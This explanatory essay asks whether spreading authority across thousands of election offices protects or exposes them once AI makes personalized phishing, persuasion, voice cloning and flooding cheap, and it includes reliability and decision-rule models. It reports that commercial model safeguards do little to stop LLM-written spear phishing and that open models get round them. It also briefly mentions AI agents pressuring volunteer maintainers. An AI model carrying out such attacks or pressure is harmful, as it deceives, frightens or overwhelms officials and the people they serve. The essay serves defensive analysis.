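# Decentralized institutions under cheap personalized attack, and the lessons for AI oversight

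## What are decentralized institutions, and what is a cheap personalized attack?

A decentralized institution is one whose decisions come from many separate offices, none of which can simply command the others. American elections are the standard example. Most of the people in such offices are low-level officials, such as county clerks, small-town mayors and individual auditors, who have a small, specific public power and little staff or protection. A personalized attack uses facts about a person or office to tailor deception, harassment or flooding to that target. Artificial intelligence has made such attacks cheap enough to aim at thousands of minor officials at once, and it is unclear whether spreading authority among these officials makes an institution safer or more exposed. The answer also matters for distributed AI oversight, in which several separate bodies, rather than one regulator,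 check AI developers and their systems.

### How American elections divide authority

No national agency runs American elections. The Constitution leaves the "times, places and manner" of voting mainly to the states, and local officials do the daily work, usually a clerk or election supervisor with some staff and volunteers, according to ABC News' *Why American elections are so complicated — and secure* (2026). The country has more than 10,000 election jurisdictions. The smallest are towns with a few hundred registered voters and the largest has over 5 million, according to *Who is in charge of elections in my state?* (2025) from the Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a federal agency that gives these offices guidance but has no regulatory power over them. In 36 states, counties have the main responsibility for elections, and they oversee more than 100,000 polling places and 630,000 poll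 workers in each election cycle, according to the National Association of Counties (NACo, 2025).

States typically write election rules, while localities carry them out and pay most of the cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State and Local Role in Election Administration* (2019). Congress can overrule both through preemption, in which a national law overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject, but it has used this power sparingly in elections. Political scientists call the general pattern polycentric governance, meaning rule by several overlapping centers of authority that are partly independent of one another.

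The word "decentralized" covers three properties that can vary separately: how many offices there are, how independent they are, and how much each can decide alone.

The number of offices is the easiest measure to count and probably the least informative. One jurisdiction out of 10,000 may have three hundred voters or five million, so an attacker who reaches a single office could affect very few voters or a great many.

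An office's independence depends partly on who can give it orders. State officials have more influence over local ones in some states than in others, and even a binding rule may go unenforced. Wisconsin requires its municipalities to program voting machines on computers isolated from the internet, but in 2018 a spokesman for the state's election commission admitted that it had no staff to check, according to Good (2018), in *When it comes to election cybersecurity*. Offices that take no orders from each other can still depend on the same suppliers. A small number of vendors and contractors service the equipment of many local governments, and in Michigan about three quarters of counties used the same two companies for their pre-election programming, each with 10 to 20 employees, according to the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman (2017), in *Expert Testimony before the US Senate Select Committee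 on Intelligence*. An intruder in one of those companies could reach dozens of counties at once. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when many offices fail at once because they share a supplier, a tool, a belief or a source of information. Pennsylvania's 67 counties used ten kinds of voting machine in 2018, so an attacker exploiting flaws in the machines themselves faced closer to ten separate targets than 67.

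Authority, the third property, is what an office can do without anyone else's consent. For example, a state may set general guidelines for voting technology and let local officials choose the machines and lay out the ballots. Within an office, that power may belong to one person or to a board. In most of Illinois a county clerk holds it, but cities and counties there may replace the clerk with a board of election commissioners, and Wisconsin requires a three-member board in its largest cities and counties, according to NACo's *America's County Governments*. An attacker who needs to fool only the clerk in one county may need to fool two of the three board members in another. Similarly, when a decision involves several offices, the decision rule is how many of them must agree before something happens, which could be any one, some larger number, or all.

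### "No single point" and "the weakest link"

The current argument over whether this structure is secure dates from around the 2016 presidential election, when Russian hackers probed election systems across the country. Two months before the vote, David Becker, a former Justice Department voting-rights lawyer, told a House committee that there was no "single or concentrated point of entry for a hacker", and that a hacker would have to get through thousands of separate points to change a national result (Becker 2016, *Testimony of David J Becker*). Officials and lawyers made similar arguments after the election. Vermont's secretary of state called local autonomy "our best asset against cyberattacks" (Condos 2018, *Statement Before the U S Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*). Adav Noti, a former Federal Election Commission lawyer, said that having more than 10,000 election agencies would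 have made it "really difficult" for the Russians to interfere with the running of the 2016 election (Campaign Legal Center, *Footsoldiers of democracy, election officials became targets of rage*).

Noti added that the same dispersal makes it hard for any one administration or officeholder to sway an election. This argument is separate from the one about hackers because it concerns an attacker at the top of the government. Olson (2026), in *Federalism Saved Us*, grants the point about hackers, that there is "no way the whole thing can fail at once", but thinks the best reason for local control is that it leaves no central election machinery for a president to seize. By November 2026 federal judges had rejected the Trump administration's lawsuits for state voter rolls 26 times in a row, with four cases still pending. Courts and statutes deserve at least as much credit for this as the number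 of election offices, but a single national election agency would have given the president far more leverage.

The opposing view is that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. A weakest-link system fails as soon as any one of its parts fails. The best-known version of this view for elections comes from a journalist, Vasilogambros (2018), who wrote in *Is Your County Elections Clerk Ready for Russian Hackers?* that the weakest link in any local voting system is the "one county clerk who's been on the job for three days" and opens the wrong email file. Maurice Turner, a technologist at the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, told Vasilogambros that most people handle suspicious email well but that a few will always click, whatever their training. The article also shows that some local officials took the threat less seriously than others. The elections director of Monroe County,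 Pennsylvania, in a state the Russians had targeted, asked how anybody could hack a county where "nothing is hooked up to anything".

The two slogans do not quite contradict each other, because Becker was talking about the national vote count and Vasilogambros about a county or state system, which one careless click can open to attackers. Becker also had three reasons for confidence besides decentralization. The voting machines were guarded and tested, they were not connected to the internet, and there were paper records, which most states checked after the vote. People who repeat Becker's slogan tend to leave out these other reasons, although the paper records and audits provide much of the protection.

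Halderman testified that in a close election "decentralization can actually work against us", because an attacker can probe the important swing states, find the places with the weakest protection and strike there. A sitting secretary of homeland security and a predecessor gave senators much the same warning, according to WABE's *Swing States A Special Vulnerability In Achieving Election Security, DHS Says*. The attacker needs to defeat only enough of the 10,000 offices in the right places, and can choose which. Some experts think decentralization both helps and hurts. Steve Povolny, then head of advanced threat research at the security company McAfee, told Good that the variety of systems makes it harder to exploit many of them through one flaw, but that the complexity ends up favoring the attacker if it is a nation state or a very determined group.

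### Forms of attack and their results

Deception means getting someone to believe something false. Attackers usually deceive officials by phishing, which means sending a message that looks legitimate and tricks the reader into opening a harmful file or giving up a password. A personalized phishing message to a county clerk might use the name of the clerk's supervisor and mention the company that services the county's machines.

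Harassment means threats and abuse. One in three local election officials reported experiencing threats, harassment or abuse for doing their jobs, according to *States Must Take the Lead on Election Security* (2024), a brief from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. On Election Day 2024, bomb threats targeted at least 67 polling places.

Flooding means sending an office more requests, complaints or submissions than it can process. The Brennan Center's brief mentions denial-of-service attacks on election websites, in which attackers send a site so much traffic that it stops responding. This is a crude form of flooding because the traffic isn't tailored to anyone. A personalized flood might be four hundred records requests to one town clerk, each naming a real precinct and a plausible complaint, so that the clerk couldn't safely discard any of them unread.

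The same form of attack can lead to different results for the attacker. For example, a frightened clerk may obey or quit.

Capture means the official does what the attacker wants, whether fooled, bribed or frightened. It doesn't require bad intent, so it includes the clerk three days into the job who opens the file. Paralysis means the official stops acting, resigns or is overwhelmed. Illinois had a mild case in 2016, when it closed its online registration website after hackers stole data on about 76,000 voters, according to Brookings' *States and localities are on the front lines of fighting cyber-crimes*. Discredit means the official acts correctly but the public no longer believes it. In 2024 foreign adversaries circulated fake videos of people posing as election workers, to cast doubt on an election that the real workers were running properly.

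Whether decentralization is "secure" can depend on which of these results is meant. Brookings notes that a single cyberattack can hardly take down the whole American election system, but an adversary who wants to sow doubt needs to compromise only a few parts of it. So the 10,000 offices can be a strong defense against capture of the national result but a weak one against discredit. Halderman described how hackers could discredit an election without altering a vote. They would make the reporting systems send the news media wrong early results on election night, and widespread distrust would follow even though officials corrected the error. Vasilogambros reported that Nancy Blankenship, the clerk of Deschutes County, Oregon, worried less about changed votes than about the loss of public confidence. The county voted by mail and counted its ballots on equipment with no internet connection.

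A remedy for one result can also cause another. When Illinois shut down its registration site, it closed the hole the hackers had used but also stopped voters from registering there. Provisional ballots, which officials set aside until they confirm that the voter is eligible, protect people whose names an intruder has deleted from the rolls, but they slow the count and add to the confusion. If a state requires two offices to approve every change to the voter list, an attacker must capture both to make a false change but can block all changes by paralyzing either one.

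### What "cheap" changes

Fitting an attack to one person used to take skilled labor. Somebody had to find out what the target did all day and whom the target trusted, and then write something convincing in the right voice. Let *c* be the cost of one such attempt, *p* the chance that it works, and *v* what success would be worth to the attacker. An attacker who cares only about gain will make the attempt when

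*p* × *v* > *c*.

For a cabinet secretary, *v* is large enough to justify hours of preparation. For the clerk of a town with three hundred voters, *v* is tiny, and hardly anyone would have bothered with an attack while *c* included a day of an expert's time. Obscurity protected these officials better than any training did. When *c* falls far enough, they lose that protection, even though their office and its powers are the same as before.

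As an invented example, if a tailored message takes eight hours of skilled work, writing to 10,000 election offices would take 80,000 hours, or forty years of full-time work for one person. If software does the research and writing, and a person spends one minute on each message, the job takes about 167 hours, or roughly a month. The real times would have to be measured, but even much smaller savings would make it practical to target minor officials.

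This weakens one of the main supports of the "no single point" argument. "It's hard to hack thousands of different systems," James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said in a conference call that Good quoted in 2018. Much of the difficulty came from having to adapt the attack to each system, and AI can do that work at little cost. The effect has limits, because an email that persuades someone still can't change paper ballots in a locked box.

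When attacks are cheap, the attacker also doesn't have to choose targets. Halderman's attacker had to search for the weakly defended places before striking. An attacker who can afford to write to every office may do that and see who answers, and repeating a failed attempt costs almost nothing. Turner's few people who always click then matter much more, because the attacker no longer needs to know in advance who they are.

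An attacker who writes to everyone is likely to be noticed. If a strange message goes to ten thousand offices, an alert clerk in any of them can report it, but the report helps the other offices only if it reaches them. In 2016 warnings were poorly shared. In Washington State, the staff of Secretary of State Kim Wyman saw suspicious activity on their servers that year, but the Department of Homeland Security did not confirm until September 2017 that Washington was among the 21 states whose systems hackers had targeted. Wyman and other state officials said in 2018 that coordination had improved. By October 2026 it was getting worse again. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, reported weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners ahead of the midterm elections, while AI was giving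 foreign operatives cheaper ways to produce and spread deceptive messages.

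## How cheap and effective are AI-made personalized attacks?

Experiments can measure the cost *c* of an attempted attack and the chance *p* that it works. Researchers have measured these most thoroughly for phishing. They have also run large experiments on AI persuasion, though not on officials. Voice impersonation has documented cases but no success rates, and the evidence on automated harassment is even weaker.

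### A field experiment at a German university

The best evidence on phishing comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., USENIX Security 2026). The experiment involved 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig, including researchers, administrators, technicians and working students, and was part of the university's existing phishing training.

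For the automated tailored emails, software looked up each person's address on the web, wrote a short profile, and composed an email to suit it. Most of these emails were conference invitations, offers to collaborate or administrative notices. For comparison, a senior researcher with expertise in phishing wrote 100 tailored emails by hand from the same information, spending five minutes reading and two minutes writing for each. Two generic emails used the same text for every recipient. One was a fake password reset modeled on the university's earlier training emails, and the other was an invitation, written by a language model, to a survey about communication at the university.

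Web searches found information about 4,010 of the employees, just over half. The researchers sent most of them a tailored email but set aside 600 to receive a generic one. The searches found nothing about the other 3,731, so those employees could only get generic emails.

Ten percent of the people who were sent an automated tailored email clicked its link. The click rate was 4.1% for the password-reset email and 3.7% for the survey email. Of the 99 hand-tailored emails that arrived, 24 (24.2%) got a click.

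Generating 4,010 tailored emails took about 50 hours on one graphics processor and cost around $120, or $0.03 each. That price covers the searching and writing but not building the system. The emails cost about 30 cents per click, whereas the human expert spent about half an hour per click.

The expert wrote a tailored message every seven minutes and beat the software by a wide margin, so a good one evidently doesn't need a day of skilled labor. At that pace, writing to 10,000 election offices would still take one expert about seven months of full-time work, while the software could do it for about $300.

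### How much of the gain comes from tailoring

Czybik and colleagues write that tailoring almost triples the click rate, multiplying it by 2.74. That figure matches the rate for all tailored emails, including the 99 that the human expert wrote, divided by the rate for all generic ones. They also report the automated rate of 10.0% as a share of emails sent, but the other rates as shares of emails delivered. As a share of emails delivered, the automated rate is 10.4%, which slightly strengthens their case.

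A bigger problem is that the tailored and generic emails went mostly to different kinds of people. Everyone who got a tailored email had some presence on the web, but 85% of the delivered generic emails went to people with none. People without a web presence clicked on the generic emails less often than people with one, perhaps because more of them had dormant accounts or seldom used email at work. It is fairer to compare only people with public information, using the 600 whom the researchers had set aside. The researchers also divided these people into three groups of similar size by the length of the profile the software had written about each person.

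| Public information about the recipient | Clicked on automated tailored email | Clicked on generic email |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 12.7% (136 of 1,073) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| Medium | 12.1% (128 of 1,062) | 6.6% (12 of 181) |
| Much | 6.3% (66 of 1,042) | 5.5% (10 of 183) |
| All with public information | 10.4% (330 of 3,177) | 5.9% (32 of 547) |
| None | not sent | 3.6% (112 of 3,106) |

In this comparison, tailoring raised the click rate from 5.9% to 10.4%, a factor of about 1.8. Only 32 people clicked on the generic emails, so the exact factor is uncertain, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

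Even the smaller gain may not come entirely from the personal details. The tailored emails were mostly about conferences and collaborations, while the generic ones were about a password and a survey. Staff had seen fake password resets in earlier training. The experiment didn't include a conference invitation with the same text for everyone, which would have separated the effects of topic and tailoring.

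The click rates were probably too low in one respect, because the university had told its staff that a phishing exercise was coming and the researchers, for privacy reasons, used small models on their own machines instead of stronger commercial ones. They were too high in another, because the university had agreed to let all the emails through its spam filter. Czybik and colleagues report that the filter flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails "when exposed to our attacks", but they don't explain how they tested this when the filter had instructions to trust their server. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the filter would catch emails from an unknown server. They also note that a filter could have caught the campaign by its repeated sender names, and a real attacker who writes to thousands of offices may leave similar traces.

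The chance of a damaging intrusion is also lower than the 10.4% click rate, by an unknown amount. In Braunschweig the link led to a training page. A real attacker would still need the person to type in a password or open a file, and would then need that person's account to give access to something useful. Getting a click isn't much of a barrier, however. If ten people in an office click independently at these rates, the chance that at least one of them clicks is about 46% with the generic emails and 67% with the tailored ones. Ordinary phishing was already a serious threat to such an office, and tailoring makes it moderately worse.

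*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reported much more dramatic results from an earlier experiment on 101 volunteers recruited around universities. Of those sent automated tailored emails, which cost about four cents each, 54% clicked, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. But each group had only about 25 people, and the volunteers had signed up expecting targeted marketing emails, so a message from a stranger about their interests wouldn't have surprised them.

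The human experts in that study also achieved 54%, though they sent everyone in their group the same email, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects. That email, with almost no individual tailoring, did as well as the messages the AI had fitted to each person. Much of the jump from 12% to 54% may therefore have come from a better choice of message, so the Braunschweig experiment is better evidence of what tailoring adds.

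### Why people with less public information clicked more

In Braunschweig, people clicked twice as often if the software had found little about them than if it had found a lot. Tailoring hardly worked on people it had found a lot about, with 6.3% clicking on tailored emails and 5.5% on generic ones.

Czybik and colleagues attribute this to the software. When it had only a few facts, it repeated them, and the emails were short and specific. When it had a lot of material, it paraphrased, dropped details and went off topic. They tested this explanation by measuring how many words carried over from one stage to the next. The profiles of people with little public information did stay closer to the wording of the source pages. But in the last stage, when the software turned the profile into an email, the median share of profile words that reappeared was 17% for people with much public information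 and 18% for the other two groups. That difference seems too small to explain a halving of the click rate.

The recipients may also have differed. Academics with long web pages probably get many unsolicited conference invitations and have learned to delete them. They weren't noticeably warier of the generic emails, but those emails weren't about conferences.

If the software was at fault, better models will probably fix the problem. In a small trial with consenting volunteers, ChatGPT wrote better profiles than the models in the main experiment, and the human expert's 24.2% suggests how much room there is to improve. If experience protected the well-known academics, better models may help attackers less, but lesser-known people lack that protection.

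Neither explanation is reassuring for low-level officials. A county clerk's online presence is typically a name, a title and a list of duties on an official website, so clerks probably resemble the groups that clicked most. Only people the searches missed altogether escaped tailored emails, and a public office can seldom hide its staff because residents need to know whom to contact.

### Wrong details and missing reports

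In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at which details make a message believable. They asked 180 American workers for their employer, job title, duties, a coworker's first name and a project they shared with that coworker. A language model then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, each using between one and all five of these details. The participants knew the emails were fake. For each one, they said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

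The share who said they would open the link rose from 31.9% when the email mentioned only the employer to 43.0% when it used all the available information. Only the difference between these percentages is informative, because survey respondents aren't busy at work with a full inbox, so their answers don't predict real click rates.

Wrong details made the emails less convincing. About a third of the participants' comments on personalization were negative, usually because something in the email didn't match their work. One person whose email mentioned lesson plans wrote, "I don't do lesson plans." Messages were also less convincing when email seemed the wrong channel for them. Of the 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because a real colleague would have called or used the office chat.

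These results fit with the Braunschweig experiment if a few correct details help and a mass of loosely relevant material does not. But Francia and colleagues' participants supplied their own details, and an outsider would often struggle to learn about a target's coworker and a project they share. This may be easier when the target is a town clerk, because the minutes of public meetings can mention both.

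The survey also gives some evidence on whether offices would warn one another. Among people who would not open the link, the share who would report the email fell from 37% to 28% as the tailoring increased, while the share who would just delete it rose from 14% to 20%. Because more people would also open the link, the share of all emails that people would report fell from about 25% to about 16%.

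Even at a 16% reporting rate, an attack on 10,000 offices would produce many reports. The drop in reporting would matter more if the attacker wrote to only a few dozen offices in one swing state. Tailored messages also don't look alike, so whoever collects the reports may not realize they belong to the same campaign. Francia and colleagues didn't test either possibility, and they leave open whether reporting would fall in a real workplace.

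### Changing an official's mind

A phishing email can work if its target is inattentive for just a moment. Some other attacks would have to persuade the target with an argument, such as convincing a county board member that the law requires a delay in certifying an election. AI is now very good at arguing in text.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had AI systems and people try to change paid British participants' views on policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, prepared in advance and could win cash bonuses. The AI still moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than the debaters. In a separate experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about an unrelated subject, a conversation with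 the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, and one with a professional canvasser, whose firm had raised money for the same charity, increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it lost its advantage over debaters who had since been coached. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how much participants changed their views, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

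That explanation gives personal details only a small role, and the results of other research on personalization conflict. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes one experiment in which messages fitted to people's psychological profiles were clearly more persuasive, and a larger one, by Hackenburg and other colleagues in 2025, in which personalization made little difference. In persuasion, then, AI's low cost may matter more than its ability to tailor a message.

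The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again five to ten months later. Fading matters less to someone attacking an official than to someone running a long political campaign, because a board member votes on certification once and the attacker needs the new opinion to last only until the vote.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) showed in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* that getting people to have the conversation at all is a bigger obstacle. They gave 3,160 registered voters a chatbot for everyday use. With some of them, it covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific payment by about 1 percentage point,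 with a margin of error that included zero. Other participants moved by 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

The covert method failed partly because the subject rarely came up. The researchers had chosen it because it connects to everyday topics like jobs and money, and partway through they added news stories and suggested questions to steer people toward economics. Still, 40% of the people in the covert group never encountered it. But the covert chatbot's effect was also too small for this to be the full explanation. It moved people by 0.05 points on the researchers' five-point opinion scale, compared with 0.49 for the open conversation. Even if the entire covert effect came from the 60% who encountered the subject, the effect on them would have been about a sixth as large as that of one open conversation.

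Officials are easier to reach. A clerk has to read mail from the public and often has to answer it, so an attacker can raise any subject directly, in the open form that worked in the experiments. The clerk will know that the writer wants something, but so did the participants. But participants in both studies risked nothing by giving their opinions, while a clerk who acts on a bad argument may break the law or lose the job, and can ask the county attorney first. The experiments don't show how much of the effect would remain under those constraints.

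### Impersonating officials

Voice cloning lets an attacker pose as someone the target already trusts. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors had been sending text messages and AI-generated voice messages in the names of senior American officials. Many of the targets were current or former senior federal or state officials.

The following month, someone used an imitation of Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice to contact three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress on the encrypted messaging app Signal, leaving voicemails for at least two of them, according to KSL's *Rubio impersonator using AI contacted foreign ministers, cable says*. The State Department then warned every embassy and consulate, Fortune (2025) reported.

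A second alert, the FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign*, followed in December 2025 and dated the activity to at least 2023. The impostors opened with a subject the target knew well and asked almost at once to move to an encrypted app. They might then ask for money, a copy of a passport, an introduction to an acquaintance, or a code that would give them the target's contact list.

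The introductions and contact lists are especially worrying for a decentralized institution. A clerk's contacts are likely to include other clerks, the state election office and the county's equipment supplier, so one successful impersonation would give an attacker the names of new targets and a way to exploit their trust in the clerk.

The officials in these cases were mostly senior, as one would expect while attackers still chose targets for their value. By October 2026, criminals were also imitating local officials, though they targeted members of the public. In Osceola County, Florida, they cloned a voice from the sheriff's office and told residents there were warrants for their arrest. Lindsay (2026), in *AI scammers clone deputies’ voices to demand money from Osceola County residents*, reported that the voice was a deputy's, while Cole (2026), in *Police Say Scammers Used AI to Clone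 a Sheriff’s Voice*, reported that it was a sheriff's. The same month, the FBI warned that scammers were cloning candidates' voices ahead of the midterm elections to steal money and voter data, according to Markovic (2026), in *Scammers clone candidates' voices to steal cash and voter data*.

Scams like these can discredit an office that has made no mistake, even if the attacker never contacts an official. Residents who learn that the sheriff's voice may be fake have reason to distrust a real call from the sheriff. Voters could likewise distrust an election office that phones them about a problem with their ballots.

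None of these accounts gives a success rate, so they show that attackers use the method but not how well it works. It can work on professionals. Cole describes a case from February 2026 in which a private bank transferred $108 million after scammers cloned the voice of a law firm's managing partner. The impostors in the cases above relied mainly on text and voice, though Cole's outlet, 404 Media, had investigated video scams that faked both voice and face in real time.

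### Harassment and flooding

The evidence on automated harassment is much weaker than the evidence on deception. None of the experiments above measured the effect of a threat, and such an experiment would be hard to design. Researchers can test deception by sending thousands of employees a harmless fake invitation and explaining it afterward, but no university would let them send death threats. The evidence on harassment therefore has to come from surveys and incidents. The Brennan Center's figure on threats against local election officials doesn't separate messages written by software from those written by people. AI agents have also pressured volunteer software maintainers, but individual incidents can't show how often this works.

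The cost figures from the phishing experiments probably apply in part to threats. Software that can find a clerk's duties and colleagues for three cents could use them in a threat as easily as in an invitation. But developers may have a better chance of stopping threats. Heiding and colleagues found that the safeguards on commercial models did little to prevent phishing, because a good phishing email reads just like a legitimate one. A threat is usually recognizable from its text alone, so both the models' safeguards and the recipient's mail filter can detect it more easily. An attacker can avoid the safeguards by running an open model, but the email still has to pass the filter.

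The success rates for deception don't carry over to intimidation. A deceived official makes a mistake in a few seconds, while a frightened one decides over days or months whether to give in or quit. That decision may depend on whether the threat seems credible, whether the sender knows where the official lives, and whether the police respond. It is also unclear whether sending more threats works better, since a hundred may be more frightening than one, or may make it obvious that a machine wrote them.

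Success rates matter less for flooding, because the attacker doesn't have to convince anybody. An office has to log and answer a records request whether or not it trusts the person who sent it. Four hundred plausible requests would cost about $12 to write, at three cents each. If a clerk spent an hour on each, they would take ten weeks of full-time work.

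## When does dividing authority protect, and when does it expose?

A three-cent email that gets one in ten officials to click is a modest threat to a single office. The threat to an institution with hundreds of offices depends on how their defenses combine.

### Total effort, weakest link and best shot

The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, uses a walled city to describe three kinds of defense. If the city has one wall whose strength depends on the builders' combined work, the defense depends on total effort. If the wall varies in height and the enemy will climb over at the lowest point, the defense depends on the weakest link. If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, the defense depends on the best shot. Varian took these cases from another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, who illustrated the weakest link with an island surrounded by dikes. Whoever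 builds the lowest dike determines the whole island's protection against a flood, as Arce, Kovenock and Roberson explain in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies* (2012).

The same offices can face all three cases. A state voter database that any county clerk's password can open is a weakest-link system. Detecting a phishing campaign is closer to a best-shot problem, because one clerk who raises the alarm can protect the others. Clearing a flood of records requests depends on total effort, if the offices can share the work.

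In Varian's model, each member of a group weighs the burden of effort against the value of a reliable system. Under total effort or best shot, the member with the most to gain relative to that burden does all the work, and the rest do none. Under weakest link, nobody benefits from doing more than the least willing member, so that member's effort determines how reliable the system is. A larger group is more likely to include both someone who finds the work very easy and someone who finds it very hard. So as a group grows, a total-effort system becomes more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. Thousands of election offices will include some with no technical staff, and in a weakest-link system those offices determine the reliability of the whole.

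Weakest-link systems give people a strong motive to be careful, since anyone's lapse hurts everyone, including the person responsible. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, expected free riding to be lowest in these systems and highest in best-shot systems, where the greatest single effort determines the outcome for everyone. Their laboratory experiments supported this prediction. If a state relies on any one alert clerk to report a phishing campaign, each clerk may therefore leave it to the others.

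### How many offices have to fail

Careful officials can also be unlucky. Suppose that each of *n* offices fails with the same probability *p*, and that the failures are independent, so that one office's failure makes no other more likely. The chance that every office holds is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and three other formulas follow:

- At least one office fails: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ
- All the offices fail: *p*ⁿ
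- At least *k* offices fail: the sum of C(*n*, *i*) × *p*ⁱ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every *i* from *k* to *n*

In the last formula, C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to pick *i* offices out of *n*. Each term of the sum is the chance that exactly *i* offices fail.

If 100 offices each have an independent 5% chance of falling to an attack, five will fall on average. An attacker who needs only one office has a 99.4% chance of success. That chance drops to about 3% if the attacker needs ten offices, and to less than one in 10³⁸ if the attacker needs a majority of 51.

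Better training gives only limited protection against the first kind of attacker. If every office cuts its risk from 5% to 1%, the chance that at least one falls is still 63%. To lower that chance to 5%, each office would have to cut its risk to about one in 2,000.

By the same formula, people may become less willing to defend a weakest-link system. *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) models a network whose members can each spend money on protection, which helps everybody, or on self-insurance such as backups, which limits only their own losses. If each of 100 members has a 1% chance of neglecting protection, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. The other 99 may then reasonably decide that protection is a waste of money and buy backups instead. In a large network, even a rumor that one member might stop paying for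 protection can be enough to make everyone stop.

An institution can't always choose how many failures it can survive. After its bomb at a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher in the 1980s, the IRA told the British government, "We only have to be lucky once." Arce and colleagues observe that the public may judge a government by whether it stops every attack, which turns unconnected targets into a weakest-link system. Elections can be discredited in the same way. In the example with 100 offices, attackers have almost no chance of capturing a majority, but they are almost certain to capture at least one, and that may be enough to make people doubt the result.

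### Approving and blocking

The decision rule sets how many officials an attacker needs. Suppose five reviewers decide whether to approve a change to voting software, and an attacker has a 10% chance of fooling each of them. If one approval is enough, the attacker succeeds 41% of the time. If the change needs three approvals, the figure is 0.9%, and if it needs all five, 0.001%.

This seems to make a strong case for unanimity, but an attacker may want to stop a good change instead of pushing through a bad one. When *k* of *n* reviewers must approve, the attacker has to fool *k* of them to get a false approval but only has to disable *n* − *k* + 1 to block a sound one. Disabling a reviewer might mean frightening the person into resigning or flooding the office with paperwork. If the chance of disabling each reviewer is also 10%, the two risks mirror each other:

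| Approvals required | Attacker gets a false approval | Attacker blocks a sound approval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8.1% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A simple majority looks like a sensible compromise here only because the two attacks are equally likely to work. Disabling a reviewer, for example by flooding, may well be easier than fooling one. If an attacker has a 30% chance of disabling each reviewer, they can block a unanimous decision 83% of the time and a majority decision 16% of the time. Requiring only two approvals would cut the chance of a block to 3%, but would let through more false approvals. The right choice depends on which mistake does more harm. A delayed software update may be a nuisance, but it is a crisis if a county can't certify its election by the legal deadline.

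Some boards count only the votes of members who take part. That makes it harder to block a decision, but it lets an attacker scare off the careful reviewers and then fool the ones who remain.

### Errors that fool everyone

All of these figures assume that the reviewers fail independently. Now add a 5% chance of a shared error that fools all of them at once. They might all rely on the same faulty testing tool, for example, or on the same forged report. If *q* is the chance of the shared error and *P* is the attacker's chance of success without it, the new chance is

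*q* + (1 − *q*) × *P*.

When the attacker needs only one reviewer, this raises the risk slightly, from 41% to 44%. When the attacker needs three, the risk rises from 0.9% to 5.8%. The risk rises most under the rule that had seemed strongest, where the attacker needs all five. It goes from 0.001% to just over 5%, about 5,000 times as high.

Adding reviewers can't bring the risk below *q*. The risk is 14.5% with one reviewer, 6.0% with two and 5.1% with three. Adding more reviewers after the third barely reduces it, so the institution would do better to give one of the existing reviewers a different testing tool.

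A shared weakness is hard to see in the reviewers' individual records. If two reviewers are each wrong in 10% of cases and their mistakes are independent, they will both be wrong in 1% of cases. If half of each one's mistakes come from a common source, they will both be wrong in about 5%. Each reviewer's error rate is 10% either way, so someone would have to check whether they went wrong on the same cases.

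Sharing suppliers also makes failures rarer but larger. Suppose that the 100 offices from the earlier example depend on ten suppliers, with ten offices each. Each supplier independently has a 5% chance of falling, and an office falls if and only if its supplier does. On average, five offices still fall. But the chance that at least one office falls drops from 99.4% to 40%, while the chance that a majority fall rises from practically zero to about one in 360,000. If all 100 offices use a single supplier, both chances are 5%. A small office may still gain from sharing a supplier, because a good supplier can probably protect a server better than a town clerk can.

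Grossklags and colleagues warn managers against treating backup systems as independent. They also describe malicious programs that carry several exploits, so one program can break into different kinds of computer. Software for personalized deception can similarly adapt each message to the office that receives it. Clerks in offices with no common supplier may still fall for the same trick, since they have similar duties and often similar training. Real failures are therefore likely to cluster more than the simple formulas imply.

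### When an attack pays

An attack is profitable only when its chance of success times its value exceeds its cost, and this used to protect most people from tailored deception. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) separates attacks whose cost barely rises with the number of targets, such as mass phishing, from those that take work for each target, such as tailored phishing. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, attackers who had to work on each target needed people of well above average value and ignored everyone else. That helps explain why most people who neglected basic precautions came to no harm. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) notes that knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would have cost far more than the information was worth.

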